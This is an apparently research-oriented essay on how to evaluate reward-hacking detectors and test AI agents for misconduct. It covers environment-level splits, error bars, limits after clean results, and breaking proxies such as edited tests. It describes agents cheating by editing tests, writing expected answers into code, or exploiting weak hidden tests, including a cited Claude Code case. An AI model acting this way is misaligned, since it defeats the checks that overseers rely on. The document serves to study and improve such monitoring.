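Shared environments, templates and seeds are visible in the suite's design, but other shared features are easier to overlook. For example, if one agent produced all 2,400 episodes, no way of splitting them can show how well the detector would work on another agent's episodes.

Episodes can also share a kind of hack. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes detectors trained on one kind of hack and tested on another. AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 when detectors transferred between flattering the user and exploiting a preference for long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when they transferred to or from cheating on code. If agents rewrite tests only in the coding environments, holding out those environments also removes that hack from the training data, so you can't tell from the score which of the two mattered.

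*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a real collection of this type, with 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The test set consists of whole combinations of environment and algorithm. Unless all five combinations for an environment are in the test set, the detector has already trained in that environment, and its score supports only a claim about new combinations. The training and test episodes also share labelling methods. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes, and the rest were labelled as hacking if at least three of six detectors agreed. Testing a new detector on the rest would partly measure how well it agrees with those six.

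### Measuring the dependence

The intraclass correlation of the labels shows how much a detector could gain by recognising an environment. The width of the error bars should depend instead on the intraclass correlation of the detector's errors.

If the agent hacks in 72% of episodes in six environments and in 28% in the other six, the environment-level correlation of the labels is 0.2. A predictor that uses only the environment's name has an AUROC of 0.72 under a split by run. Under a split by environment, the test environments' names don't appear in the training set, so the predictor can only guess. The evaluator should build such predictors for templates and tasks too, and report their scores next to the detector's.

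Suppose the detector's errors also have a correlation of 0.2 within each environment. Each environment has 200 episodes, so the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, and the 2,400 episodes give about as much information as 59 independent ones.

The figure of 59 independent episodes is uncertain because the intraclass correlation is estimated from only 12 environments. If the environment effects are roughly normal, an estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.42, which corresponds to roughly 100 down to 30 independent episodes. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for an intraclass correlation. Here it is about 0.07, and reaching 0.03 would take about 60 environments of this size.

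The third measurement is the similarity between each test episode and its nearest neighbour in the training data. It can reveal links that the suite's labels don't record, such as two templates that different authors copied from the same public task. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this purpose, written for biochemical data. The software links every pair of samples whose distance is below a threshold and treats each connected group as a block. Sometimes chains of similar samples join nearly everything into one group. The software can then cut the group where links are sparse and remove training samples still linked to a test sample, which creates a buffer between the training and test sets.

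Refnd includes similarity measures for proteins, genetic sequences and small molecules, and users can add their own. For agent logs, the hard part is choosing a similarity measure. The evaluator could start with shared passages of text or the order of tool calls, then check whether detector scores fall as similarity falls.

### Blocks, buffers and coverage

For the claim about new environments, each environment is a block. Environments have clear boundaries, so the split needs a buffer only for material they share, such as a helper program that two environments use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, applied a strict rule against shared material to number sequences in which the previous k values determine the next. No run of k values from a test sequence could appear in any training sequence. An evaluator could apply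 the same rule to long passages in logs, after removing standard text, such as tool descriptions, that would otherwise link every episode to every other.

Holding out a block should not accidentally remove other conditions from training. Each environment fold in the example therefore contains environments from three different families, so at least two environments of every family remain in training. The evaluator should make the same check for the kind of hack, the programming language and the length of the logs. Length may matter a great deal for detectors, since most detectors in the RH-Detect benchmark did worse on two datasets of long tool-using episodes than on four others.

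Careful blocking can also leave too little data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests whether models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehave elsewhere. It removes every test question from the domain of the training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no questions about malware. If fewer than 100 questions about a behaviour remain, it reports no rate for that behaviour. It still reports results for the training domain, to check that the training had an effect.

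### Plotting the score against distance

A single score on held-out data doesn't show how quickly performance falls as the test data become less like the training data. Suppose the detector's AUROC, calculated within each environment and then averaged, is 0.95 when the company splits by run, 0.93 by template, 0.78 by environment and 0.76 by family. Most of the loss occurs when the environment changes, so more templates would probably help little, while more training environments might help a lot. Roberts and colleagues suggest setting a minimum useful score and calling the distance at which performance falls below it the "forecast horizon". If the company needs an AUROC of at least 0.85, the horizon lies between new templates and new environments.

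Researchers already draw such curves in other fields. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) orders variants of programming problems by what they still share with a training problem, from exact copies to reworded versions to other problems in the same category or domain, and plots the pass rate at each of five levels. In biology, a method called SPECTRA creates a series of splits with decreasing overlap between training and test data. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) describes the area under the resulting curve as a summary score. The area gives easy and hard splits fixed weights, but a company should weight them by how often each situation will occur in its own use, which is the idea behind distance matching. For maps, the software package by Meyer and colleagues can plot these distances and estimate how error grows with distance.

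In *RH-Detect*, the nearest real counterpart to the example, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector and tested it on data of varying similarity to its training data. The table shows AUROC before and after training on free-form responses.

| Test data | Before training | After training | Change |
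|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the six training datasets | 0.783 | 0.997 | +0.214 |
| A dataset left out of training (average of six) | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.587 | 0.445 | −0.142 |

The three test sets differ in difficulty, so the change from training is more informative than the final score. Training helped greatly on familiar datasets and only slightly on new ones, and it made the detector worse than guessing on a new format. Quan and colleagues kept identical prompts on the same side of each split, because several datasets pair the same prompt with both a hacking and an honest response. They did not check for paraphrases, so even the second row may be somewhat optimistic.

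The same kind of plot works for an agent trained to behave well, with the rate of misconduct as the score. The nearest tests would reword the training scenarios, and later ones would use new scenarios, new environments and new formats. The farthest tests could follow *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which an automated auditor generates new scenarios for the same fault that share neither content nor format with any benchmark.

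An alignment plot should also show how often the agent completes its task at each distance from the training conditions. An agent that can't work out how to use an unfamiliar payment system can't misuse it either, so its misconduct rate may fall with distance only because it is becoming less capable. A low misconduct rate is therefore reassuring only at distances where the agent is still competent. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent remained competent in unfamiliar levels but no longer pursued the intended goal.

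### The final test and its error bars

If the company will tune its detector, it should set aside one fold of environments at the start and carry out all the earlier steps with the other nine environments. Linnenbrink and colleagues also recommend a separate test set, split from the rest by the same logic as the cross-validation folds. After fixing the detector and its alarm threshold, the company tests them once on the environments it set aside.

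A held-out dataset can easily become part of development if its results guide the choice of method, as happened in Quan and colleagues' work. Their training lowered AUROC on one left-out dataset, School of Reward Hacks, from 0.869 to 0.729. That result led them to try reinforcement learning with the same dataset left out, which produced a gain of 0.018 that was not statistically significant.

Confidence intervals should treat each environment as one observation. Suppose the detector is right in 80% of 2,400 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 1.6 points. If the episodes come from 12 environments and results within an environment have a correlation of 0.2, treating each environment as one observation gives about plus or minus 11.5 points. This interval is still approximate because the folds share training data, so the 12 results are not fully independent.

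RH-Detect can be reanalysed in the same way. The average gain of 0.036 has a standard deviation of 0.021, but this standard deviation measures variation between three training runs with different seeds. The gains on the six datasets range from −0.140 to +0.239. If the six datasets are a random sample of possible datasets, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −0.09 to +0.16, so it is unclear whether this training helps on new sources.

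The last step is to state the scope of the result. In the example, this statement would name the agent that produced the logs, the four families, the kinds of hack that occurred, the number of environments and how the company chose them. Public reports rarely include this much detail. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine safety disclosures by AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the disclosures described how the trials depended on each other.

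### When an agent never misbehaves

The company could also use the suite to test an agent directly. Suppose that a new agent completes all 2,400 episodes without a single case of reward hacking. If each independent trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

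upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

For 2,400 independent episodes, the limit is about 0.12% for the share of episodes in which the agent misbehaves. For 12 environments drawn at random, the limit is about 22% for the share of environments in which the agent would misbehave at least once in 200 episodes.

Which limit is relevant depends on the claim, as with the splits:

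| Target population | Independent units, none affected | Upper limit on the share of affected units |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same 600 tasks | 2,400 runs | 0.12% |
| New tasks from the same 120 templates | 600 tasks | 0.5% |
| New templates in the same 12 environments | 120 templates | 2.5% |
| New environments of the same kinds | 12 environments | 22% |
| New families of environments | 4 families | 53% |

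Each row assumes the company drew its units at random from that row's population. The share of episodes with misconduct can't exceed the share of affected units, so the last column also limits the episode rate in each population. In new environments, the episode rate could approach 22% only if the agent misbehaved in almost every episode in the affected environments.

Assuming a value for the correlation gives a tighter limit. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each environment's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. The limit on the episode failure rate in new environments is about 1.5% with a correlation of 0.2 and about 4.2% with a correlation of 0.5. Kaur warns against entering the 59 effective episodes into the simple formula, which would give 5%, because the formula requires a count of real independent trials. The correlation can't be estimated from a clean result,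 because all the outcomes are identical, so the company would have to take a value from an agent that does misbehave.

The choice of unit changes published results too. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false admissions among 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. Counting 54 combinations of component and operating regime instead lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and a preset tolerance of 20%, and it makes no claim about unseen classes of component.

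Kaur adds two cautions. If an expert tries a hundred attacks on a model and adapts each one to the last response, those attacks count as one trial because they depend on each other. A clean result is also weak evidence unless the test could have provoked the failure, so the company should run a second agent, known to hack rewards, through the same suite. If that agent hacks in only four of the 12 environments, the other eight provide little evidence about the first agent.

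Even if an agent never misbehaves in a test, we can't infer any limit on its misconduct outside the test without an assumption that connects the two, such as that the test cases were randomly sampled from the target population.

A developer who finds and fixes failures during testing instead wants to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives an upper limit on this chance after every test. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit loses its guarantee if the developer checks repeatedly and decides when to stop based on the results. The method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the target population, though an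 extension allows draws from a different but known mix. In the example suite, the independent draws would be the 12 environments, too few to lower the limit much.

### Breaking a regularity on purpose

New environments do not reveal a shortcut that works in all of them, as research on goal misgeneralization has shown. The evaluator has to choose a regularity and break it. Suppose that agents in the suite usually cheat by editing the tests their work must pass, and that honest agents never edit them. A detector could then get a perfect score under every split in the table by flagging edited tests. To separate the proxy (edited tests) from the target (cheating), the suite needs all four combinations:

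| | Agent edits the tests | Agent leaves the tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Makes a check pass whatever the program does | Writes the expected answers into the program |
| Honest | Updates an outdated test because the user asked for it | Repairs the fault |

The original episodes fill only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The company should add templates for the other two cells to every environment, and at first use them only for testing. It can then compare scores on the usual and new combinations in both familiar and held-out environments. If scores fall on the new combinations even in familiar environments, the detector relied on the edited tests. If they fall only in held-out environments, the unfamiliar surroundings are the more likely cause. Since every environment contains both kinds of episode, the company can take the difference between their scores within each environment,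 which cancels out that environment's own difficulty. With 12 environments, it can therefore detect a shortcut more clearly than it can measure overall accuracy.

For an agent, the proxy may be passing the tests it can see, while the intended goal is a program that works. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward-hacking benchmark, separates the two with a second, hidden set of tests. A program that passes only the visible tests is suspicious. Hidden tests are also imperfect. In three cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 exploited weak test cases and passed both sets without writing a general solution.

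The regularity can also be a feature of the surroundings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small grid world in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in later use. Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would expose an agent that had learned to follow them.

Unfamiliar cases need a separate score. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) compares an agent trained with rewards anywhere in a room with one trained only with rewards in the southern part. Both succeeded almost every time on the usual test distribution, so an analyst could conclude that both generalize. An evaluator who deliberately varies the reward's location and reports the result for each location is much more likely to find a difference.

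### More environments or more runs?

The example's main weakness is that it has only 12 environments. If the company reserves three of them for the final test, the 600 episodes in that test provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. For a detector that is right 80% of the time, the 95% interval would be about 45 points on either side. Three environments are enough to detect a complete collapse but too few to measure accuracy.

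The company could instead spread the same 2,400 episodes across 48 environments, with 50 episodes in each. At the same correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 222 independent episodes instead of 59. A clean result would put the upper limit on the share of affected environments at about 6% instead of 22%, although 50 episodes per environment are more likely than 200 to miss a rare failure. Getting the limit below 10% takes 29 clean environments, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

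Environments take more work to produce than runs, but evaluators can sometimes adapt existing ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this by planting a flaw whose use a program can detect. Someone has to fit the flaw to each environment by hand, and the method is unsuitable for complex environments that already contain bugs. It also can't always establish intent, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weak agent may trigger the flaw by accident. If one team plants the same kind of flaw everywhere, even 48 environments may provide little evidence about other kinds.

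Blocking can also make a useful detector look bad. If a company's agent will work in the same 12 environments for years, rejecting the detector for failing in a new family would leave those environments without a monitor. Publishing all four scores makes this mistake less likely.

After the final test, the company can retrain the detector on all 12 environments. Roberts and colleagues expect the earlier estimate to overstate the error of a model trained on more data, so the retrained detector may be better than its test score, but no unseen environment is left to check it. A team also needs new test environments whenever it studies the detector's failures in the locked ones and changes the detector in response, though it can still use the old ones for training. A company that releases a detector every quarter and locks three environments for each test therefore has to build 12 a year, as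 many as in its whole original suite.
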